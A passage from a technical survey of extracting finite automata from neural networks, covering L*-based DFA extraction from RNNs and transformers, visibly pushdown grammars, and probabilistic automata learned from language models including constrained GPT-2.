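The 134-state DFA for the email network was almost useless as a description of it. The network had classified every training string correctly, so the DFA's near-random accuracy on those strings means it agreed with the network only about as often as chance. Each of its 134 states reflects a real difference in the network's answers. But the counterexamples used to find them had at most seven symbols, while the training strings had up to 34, and we may learn little about longer strings from distinctions that matter for very short ones. L* proposed this DFA after 178 seconds and was still working on the next one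 when time ran out. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what the network had learned.

The 441-state automaton for JSON lists has the opposite problem. It agreed with the network on every string the researchers tried, but it is far too large for a person to understand. Its size shows that the network's behaviour is complicated.

Extra time improves the extracted DFA's accuracy only a little. For the extended version, the researchers took networks that had scored below 80% on their own test sets and ran the extraction with limits from 50 to 1,000 seconds. For one group of LSTMs, twenty times as much time increased the average DFA size from 116 to 810 states, but raised agreement with the network only from about 85% to 90%. L* spent most of the time filling in its table after each counterexample, and in the longest runs a single update took more than 300 seconds.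 The equivalence queries, which search for counterexamples, took less than 1.5 seconds on average. The groups of hidden states also hardly changed. These runs ended with 1,029 to 1,035 groups on average, nearly all of them left over from the crude first split.

L* also cannot ignore a network's mistakes. If a network follows a simple rule with scattered exceptions, L* treats each exception it finds as part of the target and adds states for it. This helps someone looking for errors, but it can obscure the simple rule for someone who wants a summary. In some runs, Weiss and colleagues saw DFAs grow beyond 30,000 states, so they set time or size limits and returned the last DFA that L* had proposed.

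### Extraction without hidden states

*Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) presented a fully black-box alternative using the sampling version of L*, which works on any network that classifies strings.

The risk that L* never finishes remains, and Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks as a Method for Black Box*, deals with it by setting two limits in advance, one on the number of states and one on the length of membership queries. When L* exceeds either, it stops and returns its last DFA. This DFA has usually just failed a test, so the normal guarantee doesn't apply. But the number of failures still carries information. If the DFA and the network disagreed on k of r sampled strings, then with confidence 1 − δ the true rate of disagreement is at most about

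(ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (r − k),

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of r. With ε = δ = 0.05, the fifth equivalence query draws 130 strings. One disagreement among them gives a bound of 6.1%, and three give 12.4%. The observed rate in the second case is only 2.3%, so the bound is a cautious one.

Mayr tried this on an LSTM that misclassified 43% of test strings. All 20 runs hit the 10-state limit, and together they returned six different DFAs with 11 to 13 states. These classified fewer than 5% of random strings differently from the network, so a small automaton can describe an inaccurate network well on average. But the result depended on the random samples, and because the six DFAs accept different sets of strings, at most one could match the network exactly. On an easier language, where the LSTM made no errors on the test data, all 100 runs recovered the original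 automaton.

If the user cares about only one property, a complete automaton may be unnecessary. In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine apply the learner directly to the strings that the network accepts and that violate the property. For the email network, the property could be that every accepted string contains an @, and accepting 25.net would violate it. Like other methods based on random samples, this one can miss rare violations.

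Xu, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting automata from neural networks using active learning*, kept the idea of comparing two machines but built the second by passive learning from training data, without using hidden states. They applied the method to a non-recurrent classifier of handwritten digits. To turn an image into a string, they marked each pixel as light or dark and replaced each row of 28 pixels with their sum. Their DFA did better than DFAs from passive learning alone but worse than the classifier. The conversion makes membership queries less reliable, because many images produce the same string and the classifier may give them different answers.

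### Better tests than random strings

The bracket experiment compared using hidden states with testing on uniformly random strings, which is a weak test. The extended version includes a stronger test. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU to predict the next symbol in strings with three kinds of brackets, and counted a string as accepted if the network gave every symbol and the end of the string a probability of at least 1%. Such a network can generate its own test strings, most of which contain nested brackets.

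Finding a counterexample this way took less than a second. But the string was 57 symbols long, and L* could not finish processing it in the remaining time, so it never proposed another DFA. When the researchers limited the strings to 10 symbols, L* proposed 23 DFAs, but the last one accepted ]]]}, which the network rejects. With the search through hidden states, L* reached its 24th DFA after 128 seconds, and that one correctly handled many nestings up to depth three. The search also returns the shortest counterexample available, which seems to matter about as much as speed.

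Black-box methods can find short counterexamples too. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues combine L*-style learning with conformance testing, which checks software against a model of how it should behave. They use the proposed DFA to choose the test strings. A typical test starts with a prefix that leads to a particular state, continues with a few arbitrary symbols, and ends with a suffix that distinguishes between some of the states.

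This removes most of the difficulty for brackets. Suppose L* has proposed a DFA that is correct to depth two. The prefix (( leads to its deepest state, and the suffix )) distinguishes that state from the one for strings that can no longer be balanced. There are 784 ways to put two symbols between them, and one of these gives ((())), which the network accepts and the DFA rejects. The same method works at every greater depth. A tester without access to hidden states can therefore find a counterexample in hundreds of tries, while uniform sampling finds one in hundreds of millions.

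*Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) argues that the outcome depends on the strength of the equivalence test, because all the standard learners return the same automaton if the test finds every counterexample. On this view, the 2018 result is still valid as a comparison with uniform random strings, but it does not show that finding deeply nested brackets requires access to hidden states. Conformance testing is also limited, because an alphabet of 28 symbols gives about 17 million five-symbol middles to try for each pair of prefix and suffix. A tester therefore has to sample the longer middles and can miss an exception that depends on one of them.

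Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) won first place with the testing-based method in TAYSIR, a competition in extracting simple models from recurrent networks and transformers. They also used Kearns and Vazirani's learning algorithm, which proposes roughly one new DFA for each state it adds, so the user can stop early and keep a small approximation if no finite automaton matches the network's behaviour.

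## Transformers trained on small formal languages

L* needs only a network's answers to queries, so it runs on both transformers and recurrent networks. Weiss and colleagues' search for counterexamples is harder to transfer because it follows the network's hidden state from one symbol to the next, and a transformer has no such state. In 2024, two groups of researchers proposed solutions, but they disagree about which network the resulting automaton describes.

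### No state to follow

A researcher can find out what a recurrent network does with 1101 by starting from its hidden state after 110 and feeding in one more 1. A transformer computes a list of numbers for each position, and a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions. Its answer for 1101 can depend on all four positions, so a single list from the run on 110 is not enough to continue from.

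Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, point out a further obstacle. A transformer adds information about position to each symbol, so a 1 in second place starts out with different numbers from a 1 in fifth place. They call this non-determinism, which is an odd term because a trained transformer normally gives the same answer every time it reads the same string. It does, however, lack a fixed rule that leads from one state and one symbol to the next state.

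### Extracting from an imitation

Zhang and colleagues supply the missing rule by training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer. Their transformers, from the BERT family, put a special marker at the start of each string and classify the string from the final layer's 32 numbers at that marker. The recurrent network trains on the same strings, with the transformer's answers as labels. Training also penalises any difference between the recurrent network's hidden state at the end of a string and the transformer's 32 numbers. The recurrent network uses a copy of the transformer's last layer to turn its hidden state into an answer. The researchers then apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent network.

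They tried this on 16 languages. For eight of them, the transformer made no errors on the researchers' strings and the extracted DFA agreed with it every time. The other results were more mixed, as these examples show:

| Language | Transformer is right | Stand-in agrees with transformer | DFA agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No three 0s in a row | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Brackets to depth 4 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
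| Tomita 3 (odd and even runs of 1s and 0s) | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

In the parity row, the DFA agrees with the transformer almost perfectly, which is strange because the DFA comes from the stand-in, and the stand-in agrees with the transformer no more often than chance. If all three rates refer to the same strings, the DFA and the stand-in disagree on about half of them, so the DFA does not describe the stand-in. The transformer may have given nearly every string the same answer, in which case it would be right half the time and a trivial DFA would match it. But that would not explain why the stand-in failed to copy such a simple function.

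The 69.1% for numbers divisible by 3 is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compare such rates with 50% and conclude that the DFA has captured part of what the transformer learned. They chose the strings so that about half belong to the language, but a transformer that has not learned the language may accept more or fewer than half of them. If it accepts 70%, a one-state DFA that accepts every string agrees with it 70% of the time.

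For languages the transformers had learned poorly, the DFAs had around 30 states, although each language's rule can be written as a DFA with fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformers memorise sequences. But L* separates two states only when it finds an ending for which the stand-in gives different answers, so some of the 30 states may result from the stand-in's mistakes in imitating the transformer.

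Training the stand-in on the transformer's internal representations as well as its answers improves the imitation. When the researchers used the answers alone, the DFA's agreement with the transformer fell from 97.3% to 92.6% on Tomita 3, and from 76.0% to 51.0% on Tomita 6. Even with the representations, the stand-in's transitions are not the transformer's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer has no real transitions between representations, and describe theirs as a "simulation".

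### Using the transformer's own activations

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, work without a stand-in for the transformer. They treat the activations just before its output layer as its state. To find the state that a symbol leads to, one can add the symbol to the string and rerun the transformer on the whole string. This uses the transformer as a function from strings to states, so it doesn't need an internal mechanism that turns one state into the next.

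They object that Zhang and colleagues divide up the stand-in's hidden states, so the automaton is aligned with the stand-in rather than the transformer. The objection is clearly right about where the answers come from. When L* queries the transformer itself, every distinction in the automaton is one the transformer makes. A DFA extracted from a stand-in may still agree with the transformer, but someone has to check that separately.

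Adriaensen and Maene also argue that a transformer must simulate a state if it recognises a regular language, which makes the stand-in redundant. This is true of the function from strings to answers, but the activations before the output layer are guaranteed to differ only when the outputs differ, not whenever the states do. For example, if the language requires the number of 1s to be divisible by 3, a recurrent network must have different hidden states after 1 and after 11. A transformer rejects both strings and could have identical activations before its output layer for both, because it computes its answer to 111 from all three symbols.

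Whether a trained transformer's activations separate the states therefore has to be tested empirically. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes a linear probe that reduces the outputs of all the transformer's attention and feedforward layers to two numbers, then predicts the DFA's state from them. One of the transformers reached at best 98.3% accuracy in predicting permissible next symbols, and its shortfall was easier to see in the hidden states than in that score.

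### Machines with more than two answers

Researchers train some transformers to accept or reject strings, some to name the state that a DFA would be in after each symbol, and others to predict which symbols may come next. Adriaensen and Maene cover all these tasks with Moore machines, which work like DFAs except that each state's label can come from any finite set, not just "accept" and "reject".

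As an example, take the language that contains the empty string, 01, 0101 and so on. If 0 is an opening bracket and 1 a closing one, these are the balanced strings with brackets nested at most one deep. The machine has three states, and the training task determines their labels:

| State | A string that leads there | Accept? | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 01 | yes | 0 or the end |
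| Open | 0 | no | 1 |
| Garbage | 00 | no | nothing |

The garbage state is for strings that no ending can make acceptable. L* can learn such machines with little modification. Each cell of its table holds a label, and it compares rows as before. With accept-or-reject labels, L* has to add the suffix 1 to distinguish Open from Garbage. If the labels name the states, a correct network's answers distinguish all three states before L* adds any suffix.

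Adriaensen and Maene trained small single-layer transformers, with four attention heads and 16 numbers per position, on seven languages that use only 0 and 1. Two of the languages describe a walker on a row of two or three squares who moves left or right and stays in place at the edges. Each language had 10,000 training strings of length 32 and 1,000 test strings of length 100. In the main experiment, the networks were trained to output the state. The researchers repeated each experiment with three random seeds, limited each extraction to 30 seconds, and measured accuracy and agreement on the last ten positions of the test strings.

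| Language | Network's accuracy | Machine's agreement with the network | Runs that returned the target machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Starts with 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 3 |
| Two squares | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Three squares | 95.0% | 95.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets to depth 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets to depth 2 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |

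When the extracted automaton is the target, its agreement with the network equals the network's accuracy, so the two columns are nearly identical. Most extractions took less than a third of a second. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method returns the correct automaton whenever the transformer has learned the language. The table supports this, but it does not show that the transformer has learned the language whenever the method returns the correct automaton.

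### The right machine for the wrong network

The networks trained on parity, the language of strings with an odd number of 1s, had not learned it. On average they made their first mistake after about 17 symbols, and near the end of the long strings they did no better than guessing. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026), transformers failed even to fit their training data on parity. Yet in two of Adriaensen and Maene's three runs, the extraction returned the exact two-state machine for parity in under a quarter of a second.

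The search had compared the machine with the network only on short strings, because its walk takes the shortest route to each pairing of a state with a group of activations. Suppose the activations after short strings fall into two groups, one for even and one for odd. The empty string and 1 reach both pairings, the strings 0, 10 and 11 lead back to them, and the walk ends. The walk takes longer with more groups, but a search lasting a fraction of a second still covers few of the 262,143 binary strings of up to 17 symbols.

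Anyone who looked only at the extracted machine would conclude that the network computes parity, but testing the network on long strings quickly shows that it fails on them. This is the reverse of what happened with the email network of Weiss and colleagues, where extraction revealed errors that a perfect test score had hidden. If the network's last answer on strings of length 100 is right half the time, the chance that ten random strings all agree with the parity machine is about one in a thousand. Random sampling, which did so badly on nested brackets, would have worked well here if the strings were long enough. Sampling only strings of ten symbols or fewer would probably have missed the problem, as extraction did.

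Finding long counterexamples would not have led to a small DFA. If a network is right about parity on every string of up to 17 symbols and wrong on some longer one, any DFA that matches it has at least 18 states. This follows from the bound on the length of the shortest string that distinguishes two DFAs. In the remaining parity run, L* found disagreements and had built a large machine when time ran out. The other two runs returned the two-state target, so this run accounts for the whole gap between 45.8% and 49.6% in the averages. Its machine therefore agreed with the transformer about 11 percentage points more often than the two-state machine would have.

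### Networks without a garbage state

Adriaensen and Maene used the same method to study networks trained only on strings that belong to the language, which is a common way of training. The results for parity and the two languages with squares were similar to the earlier ones. The networks did badly on the other four languages, with 41.7% accuracy for strings that start with 1 and 0% for strings of only 1s and for both bracket languages.

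For three of these four languages, the extracted machines agreed almost completely with the networks, and each was the target machine without its garbage state, which shows what the networks had failed to learn. A network trained only on strings of 1s never sees a 0, so it can't learn from its training that a 0 makes a string invalid, and the machine extracted from it has a single state. In general, the network learns from every prefix of every training string, and no prefix of a valid string leads to the garbage state. Parity has no garbage state, because any string can be extended to one with an odd number of 1s, and the languages with squares have none either.

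(One entry in these results looks like a mistake. It lists the exact target for two of the three networks trained on brackets of depth one, but the target would have agreed with those networks 0% of the time, and the reported agreement is 100%. Presumably the entry refers to the machine without the garbage state. For brackets of depth two, all three extractions ran out of time.)

The accuracy of 0% was enough to show that these networks had failed. Another common measure, sequence accuracy, can hide the same failure. It applies to networks that predict which symbols may come next, and it counts a string as accepted if the network considered each symbol permissible when it came and the end permissible at the end. Adriaensen and Maene point out that the machine for two squares, given suitable labels, would score perfectly by this measure on brackets of depth one. The string 001 shows why:

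| Read so far | What may really come next | What the two-square machine predicts |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 or the end | 0 or the end |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 | nothing | 1 |
| 001 | nothing | 0 or the end |

After the first 0, the machine correctly predicts that only a 1 may follow. The next symbol is another 0, so the measure counts the string as rejected and excludes the remaining predictions. Those predictions are wrong because the machine continues as if the extra 0 were not there.

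Adriaensen and Maene describe such a network as having learned a different language, but that depends on how one reads its outputs. Checking only whether the string may end after 001 gives a yes, which is wrong, while checking every symbol along the way gives the right answer for every string. Weiss and colleagues used a rule of this second kind for their network that predicts brackets. A network with several outputs per string does not define a single concept, so anyone extracting one has to choose an acceptance rule before the first query.

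### Brackets as trees

A DFA can recognise a bracket language if nesting depth is limited. Without a limit, a string of brackets is balanced if closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point from left to right, and the whole string has equally many of each. In an example from *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), the string `())(()` has three of each but fails at its third symbol. The book also presents a hand-built transformer that recognises balanced strings. This does not show that training would produce one, and Altabaa and colleagues found that theories of what transformers can do are less reliable when they predict that a task is easy than when they predict that it is hard.

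A visibly pushdown grammar can describe nesting of any depth. It divides the symbols into those that open something, those that close something, and neutral ones. A machine that reads such a language keeps a stack of the things still open, and the kind of symbol alone determines whether the stack grows, shrinks or stays the same. For one type of bracket, the grammar needs two rules:

- The empty string is balanced.
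- If X and Y are balanced, so is (X)Y.

The user usually has to supply the division of the symbols. *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (Muškardin and Burgstaller, 2025) applies a learner to fixed sets of labelled strings, and this learner takes the division as an input. *V-Star* (Jia and Tan, 2024) instead infers the nesting structure from program inputs in formats such as JSON and XML.

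The extraction of these grammars from neural networks began with recurrent ones. In *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021), Barbot, Bollig and colleagues represent each string as a tree and apply a version of L* that learns from trees. An opening bracket has two branches. One holds whatever is inside the brackets, and the other holds the matching closing bracket and whatever follows it. The string (()) becomes:

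```
(
├── inside:  (
│            ├── inside:  nothing
│            └── then:    ) followed by nothing
└── then:    ) followed by nothing
```

Reading the brackets from top to bottom gives back the string. A tree automaton works from the tips upwards, giving each node a state based on its symbol and the states of its branches. For brackets it needs two states, "balanced" and "closing". The empty tips are balanced. A closing bracket is in the state "closing" if what follows it is balanced. An opening bracket is balanced if the part inside it is balanced and the part after it is closing. In the example, the inner pair becomes balanced first, then the outer pair, and deeper nesting repeats these steps. The learner's table uses trees in place of the prefixes in L*, and trees with one gap in place of the suffixes.

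Barbot and colleagues looked for counterexamples by combining random sampling with A* search, which explores the most promising options first. The search needs a recurrent network's internal state, so it does not work on transformers. Da Silva and Yovine use random sampling alone for transformers.

Da Silva and Yovine note that a visibly pushdown language can have several smallest automata, whereas a regular language has a unique smallest DFA. Two people could therefore extract equally small and equally correct machines with different structures from the same network.

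### The answers the learner fills in itself

While filling its table, Barbot and colleagues' learner generates many trees that do not have the proper shape, such as an opening bracket with nothing on either branch, which spells the unbalanced string "(". The learner records "no" for every such tree without running the network.

For some misshapen trees, this loses no information. If the inner closing bracket in the diagram were moved to the "inside" branch, leaving the "then" branch empty, the tree would still spell (()), and the properly shaped tree already records the network's answer for that string. But when a misshapen tree spells an unbalanced string, the learner assumes an answer that can only be found by querying the network. Da Silva and Yovine therefore also sent these strings to the network and logged the answers, without changing what the learner received.

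They first tried 15 languages for which answering no to an unbalanced string is always correct. The learner asked about 30,655 trees, of which 24,228 spelled unbalanced strings, and the targets rejected all of those strings. The assumption therefore supplied about four-fifths of the answers without causing any errors.

Another test target accepted every string made of brackets and the letter a. The learner returned a three-rule grammar, while the target accepted all 684 unbalanced strings that da Silva and Yovine logged. A grammar of this kind generates only balanced strings, so it can't describe a target that accepts everything. By the same reasoning, a network that accepts every string of brackets and one that recognises balanced brackets perfectly would both yield the two-rule grammar above.

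This makes it hard to learn much from a grammar extracted from a real transformer. Da Silva and Yovine used a transformer that Molinolo De Ferrari had trained on a single type of bracket. *Exploring Attention Patterns and Neural Activations in Transformer Architectures for Sequence Classification* (2024) reports perfect classification accuracy for transformers with bidirectional attention, in which each position can draw on those before and after it. The learner queried the network on 136 trees and returned exactly the two-rule grammar. But the network accepted 33 of the 78 unbalanced strings in the log, so it had not learned the language of balanced brackets.

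Random sampling could not have revealed this. The algorithm compares its proposed automaton with the answers the learner uses, including every "no" that the learner filled in itself. A random tree that spells an unbalanced string therefore counts as agreement, whatever the network would output. The statistical guarantee is valid, but it applies to the network's answers as modified by the learner.

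Da Silva and Yovine then modified the learner to use the network's real answers for unbalanced strings. When a misshapen tree spells a balanced string, the learner still supplies the answer "no" itself, to avoid recording the same answer twice. On the transformer, the modified learner queried 13,594 trees. Of these, 12,001 spelled unbalanced strings, and the network accepted 9,535 of them (79%), compared with 42% in the original run. Neither rate estimates how often the network accepts unbalanced strings in general, and the 9,535 trees may represent fewer distinct strings, because several trees can spell the same one.

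The unbalanced strings that the transformer accepted give some idea of how it fails. Da Silva and Yovine built another test target that accepts balanced strings, with or without one extra closing bracket in front. In the modified learner's run, all 1,777 unbalanced strings that this target accepted had too many closing brackets, as its rule implies. Of those the transformer accepted, 4,464 had too many closing brackets and 5,071 had too many opening ones, so a simple exception of that kind can't explain them all.

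The modified learner produced a tree automaton with 53 states, while the original learner's had two. When da Silva and Yovine converted the larger automaton into a visibly pushdown grammar, they got 259 rules, most of them unreachable or duplicated. On a random sample, this grammar accepted the same balanced strings as the two-rule one, because the conversion discarded everything the learner had found out about unbalanced strings. The hypothesis class affects what we can see of the network's behaviour, here through the form of the final description and the queries that the original learner never sent.

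Both learners can detect errors on balanced strings. Da Silva and Yovine also tested a version of the transformer with causal attention, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones. It rejected every non-empty string they tried, and both learners returned a one-state automaton that obviously did not describe balanced brackets. They mention this network only in a footnote, because it showed no difference between the two learners.

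Ordinary L* treats balanced and unbalanced strings alike, and its first table for this alphabet already includes the network's answers to ( and ). But a DFA can't represent the rule for unlimited nesting, so L* would never produce the two-rule grammar. Someone who wants the grammar can check it with strings from outside its hypothesis class. Da Silva and Yovine suggest drawing unbalanced examples from a fixed distribution, independently of the learner's queries, which would also give a proper estimate of how often the network accepts them.

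## Probabilistic automata from models that generate text

Given the beginning of a string, a network that generates text returns a probability for each symbol that could come next, including a special symbol that ends the string, rather than accepting or rejecting the string. A cut-off, such as the 1% used for the bracket network, turns these probabilities into a yes or no but discards most of the information in them. An algorithm that keeps the probabilities has to build a different kind of machine, and it needs a new rule for deciding when two prefixes belong to the same state.

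### States with probabilities

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton, or PDFA, moves between states in the same way as a DFA. Instead of accepting or rejecting, each state has a probability for every next symbol and for the end of the string, and these add up to 1. The following PDFA keeps track of whether the number of 1s so far is even:

| State | Next symbol is 0 | Next symbol is 1 | String ends |
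|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | 0.5, stay in Even | 0.3, go to Odd | 0.2 |
| Odd | 0.2, stay in Odd | 0.7, go to Even | 0.1 |

The probability of the string 101 is the product of the probabilities along its path, 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.0084.

Probabilities of whole strings shrink quickly with length. In this machine, no string of 20 symbols has a probability above 0.001, so a learner that ignored small differences would treat all long strings alike. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav avoid this in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019) by recording only the probability of the last symbol given the ones before it. Some systems report only whole-string probabilities, and *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (2024) presents a learner that works out the next-symbol probabilities from those.

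### Why "nearly equal" cannot replace "equal"

A trained network rarely gives exactly the same list of probabilities twice, so L* would keep adding states if it treated each list as a separate label, as it does with the outputs of a Moore machine. For example, the network might put the probability of ending at 0.199 after one string with an even number of 1s and at 0.203 after another, and L* would assign the two strings to separate states.

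One solution is to treat probabilities as equal if they differ by no more than some tolerance, such as 0.06, but this can leave it unclear which prefixes share a state. Suppose the network gives the symbol 1 probabilities of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 after three prefixes. Then 0.55 matches both 0.50 and 0.60, but those two don't match each other. The second prefix could share a state with either of the others, and the probabilities don't determine which. This problem can't arise in ordinary L*, because two rows that equal a third always equal each other.

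Weiss and colleagues keep the tolerance and add a clustering step. Their algorithm fills in a table much as L* does, then sorts the prefixes into groups that will become states. Any two prefixes in a group must be within the tolerance of each other in every column, and reading the same symbol must take all of them to the same group. The algorithm starts from a rough grouping and splits groups until both conditions hold. Each state's probabilities are a weighted average over its prefixes, with more weight on the more likely ones. The user can stop the algorithm at any time, and the PDFA it returns will be within the tolerance of the network on every prefix in the table.

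Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, object that such groupings are partly arbitrary. In one of their examples, a PDFA has three states that end the string with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A tolerance of 0.15 allows three ways to group these distributions. Two of them produce a machine with three states, and the other produces a machine with two.

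They also describe a model for which merging by tolerance never finishes, although a single state would be accurate enough. The model's only symbol is a. After n a's, the probability of another a is 0.4 if n is in a list whose gaps keep growing, such as 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, and 0.6 otherwise. A one-state PDFA with a probability of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.1. But a learner that merges only prefixes with similar futures can't merge a prefix whose next-symbol probability is 0.4 with one whose probability is 0.6. Because every gap in the list is different, any two positions in the list eventually lead to different probabilities, so the learner needs infinitely many states.

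### Rounding into fixed classes

The other remedy is to fix the classes in advance. *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and treats two distributions as equal if each symbol's probability falls in the same interval in both. With ten intervals, 0.50 and 0.55 fall in the same interval, and 0.60 falls in the next.

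Two distributions in the same class as a third are also in the same class as each other, so the reasoning behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem applies again. Two prefixes are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always leads to distributions in the same class. This relation, called a congruence, sorts prefixes into states in only one way. Carrasco and colleagues prove that if some PDFA matches the model up to the rounding, a version of L* with exact equivalence queries finds a smallest one. Mayr and colleagues instead answer equivalence queries with random samples, using Angluin's sample sizes.

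Rounding can separate nearly equal probabilities that lie on either side of a boundary. With ten intervals, 0.599 and 0.601 count as different, while 0.501 and 0.599 count as equal. Weiss and colleagues had considered rounding but thought it might be too aggressive near the boundaries. The number of intervals can also determine whether any finite machine matches the model. With three intervals, 0.4 and 0.6 fall in the same interval, and the model with growing gaps needs only one state. With ten, they fall in different intervals, and no PDFA matches that model.

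The classes can also reflect what the user needs. Some anomaly detectors flag a sequence if it contains a symbol that was not among the network's r most likely predictions. For them, only the set of top predictions matters, and two distributions with the same set can count as equal. Mayr and colleagues show how much this choice affects the result, using a small PDFA with five states:

| Two distributions count as equal if they agree on | States needed |
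|---|---|
| Which probabilities are at least one half | 5 |
| The order of the symbols from most to least likely | 4 |
| The most likely symbol | 3 |

A minimal DFA is determined by the network's function alone, but an extracted PDFA, including its size, also depends on which differences the user has chosen to ignore.

### Comparison with spectral extraction

Before the 2019 study, researchers had mostly extracted weighted automata from language models. A weighted automaton can follow several paths through its states at once and adds up the weights of all the paths that produce a string, which makes it more general than a deterministic automaton. According to *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), some probabilistic automata of this kind have no deterministic equivalent, but fixed-precision networks that produce a string symbol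 by symbol can't represent those automata.

The usual way to extract a weighted automaton is spectral learning. The algorithm builds a large matrix with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix, and fills each cell with the network's probability for the combined string. It then factorises the matrix to find a small number of dimensions that account for most of it, and these become the automaton's states. The automaton's weights are not always valid probabilities, even though the values in the matrix are.

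Weiss and colleagues compared the two methods on LSTMs. They trained ten on data from SPiCe, an earlier competition in predicting the next symbol, and others on small languages with a known PDFA. They also included n-grams, which predict the next symbol from a fixed number of preceding symbols, here at most five.

Their main measure was the word error rate, the fraction of positions at which the extracted model and the network disagree about the most likely next symbol. They also used a ranking score, the normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It adds up the probabilities that the network gives to the extracted model's top few choices, with less weight for lower places, and divides by the best possible total. The two measures mostly favoured the same methods. These are some of the word error rates:

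| Training data | PDFA | Spectral | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (SPiCe 1) | 9.3% | 31.9% | 33.7% |
| Synthetic (SPiCe 2) | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| Natural language (SPiCe 4) | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| Software (SPiCe 6) | 59.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |
| Biological sequences (SPiCe 10) | 65.1% | 84.5% | 34.8% |
| Cycle of nine states | 0% | 0% | 12.9% |
| Parity of the 0s and of the 1s | 0% | 0% | 18.9% |

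The PDFAs had lower error rates than the spectral automata on eight of the ten SPiCe networks. But n-grams did far better than either on six of the ten, including those trained on natural language, software and biological sequences. The n-grams came from five million strings sampled from each network. Weiss and colleagues think the n-grams did well because nearby symbols are often enough to predict the next one.

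An n-gram can't represent parity, because a long run of 0s pushes every 1 out of its window. In the last two rows, the PDFA learner recovered the exact structure of the nine-state and four-state targets and estimated their probabilities to within the tolerance. The spectral automata made the same top predictions but needed 80 and 44 states. For someone who wants to understand the network, this difference in size matters more than the equal error rates.

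The SPiCe results also show how sensitive the method is to the tolerance. For SPiCe 1, with a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm accepted a one-state machine that disagreed with the network 37.6% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.05, it built a 152-state machine that disagreed 9.3% of the time. Apart from the one-state machine, no SPiCe extraction passed an equivalence query. Seven of the ten PDFAs have about 5,000 states only because the researchers capped the table at 5,000 prefixes.

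Other researchers used the network's hidden states to help with such problems. Okudono, Waga and colleagues adapted the 2018 counterexample search to weighted automata in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019). In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (2022), Wei, Zhang and Sun concluded that exact learning scales poorly to natural language. They instead extracted transition rules and filled in the missing ones empirically.

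### GPT-2 inside a constraint

*Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) applied a congruence-based learner to GPT-2. To make the task manageable, the researchers paired the model with a guiding automaton that determines which symbols are allowed at each step. In one experiment, the guide allowed only sentences saying that a man or a woman "was trained in" one of ten fields, such as medicine, art or engineering. At each step, the researchers kept only the two most likely allowed symbols and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1.

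Every other symbol then has a probability of zero. Two prefixes might differ only in what would follow a forbidden symbol, which doesn't matter because the constrained model never produces that symbol. The researchers therefore compare prefixes only on continuations that are possible after both. They also treat two distributions as equivalent only if both give zero to the same symbols. Their algorithm, Omit-Zero, doesn't query impossible strings, which made it about 24 times as fast as a standard learner on random PDFAs with 1,000 states.

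Keeping only the most likely symbols can also remove the end-of-string symbol. In one example from the paper, a PDFA starts with b 70% of the time, and after b the end symbol is the third most likely option. If we keep the top two, no string that starts with b ends, and the probabilities of all finite strings add up to only 0.3. The learner still works because it compares next-symbol probabilities and does not need strings to end.

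GPT-2 reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the researchers had to translate each field into tokens. With a space in front, "medicine" is a single token. Without one, it becomes "med", "ic" and "ine", and its probability is the product of the three tokens' probabilities. The extracted PDFA gave very different results for the two settings:

| Text so far | Tokens with a leading space | Tokens without one |
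|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 57%, engineering 43% | art 72%, math 28% |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 65%, business 35% | art 80%, engineering 20% |

Including the space changes the most likely field for both sentences, but switching between "man" and "woman" doesn't change it in either setting. Engineering appears only for the man when the space is included and only for the woman when it isn't. The setting with spaces is closer to ordinary English, since the other seems to run words together, but even there, concluding much about gender bias from two numbers per sentence would be risky. The percentages are relative to the two fields that survived, so they don't show how likely GPT-2 was to name any of the ten.

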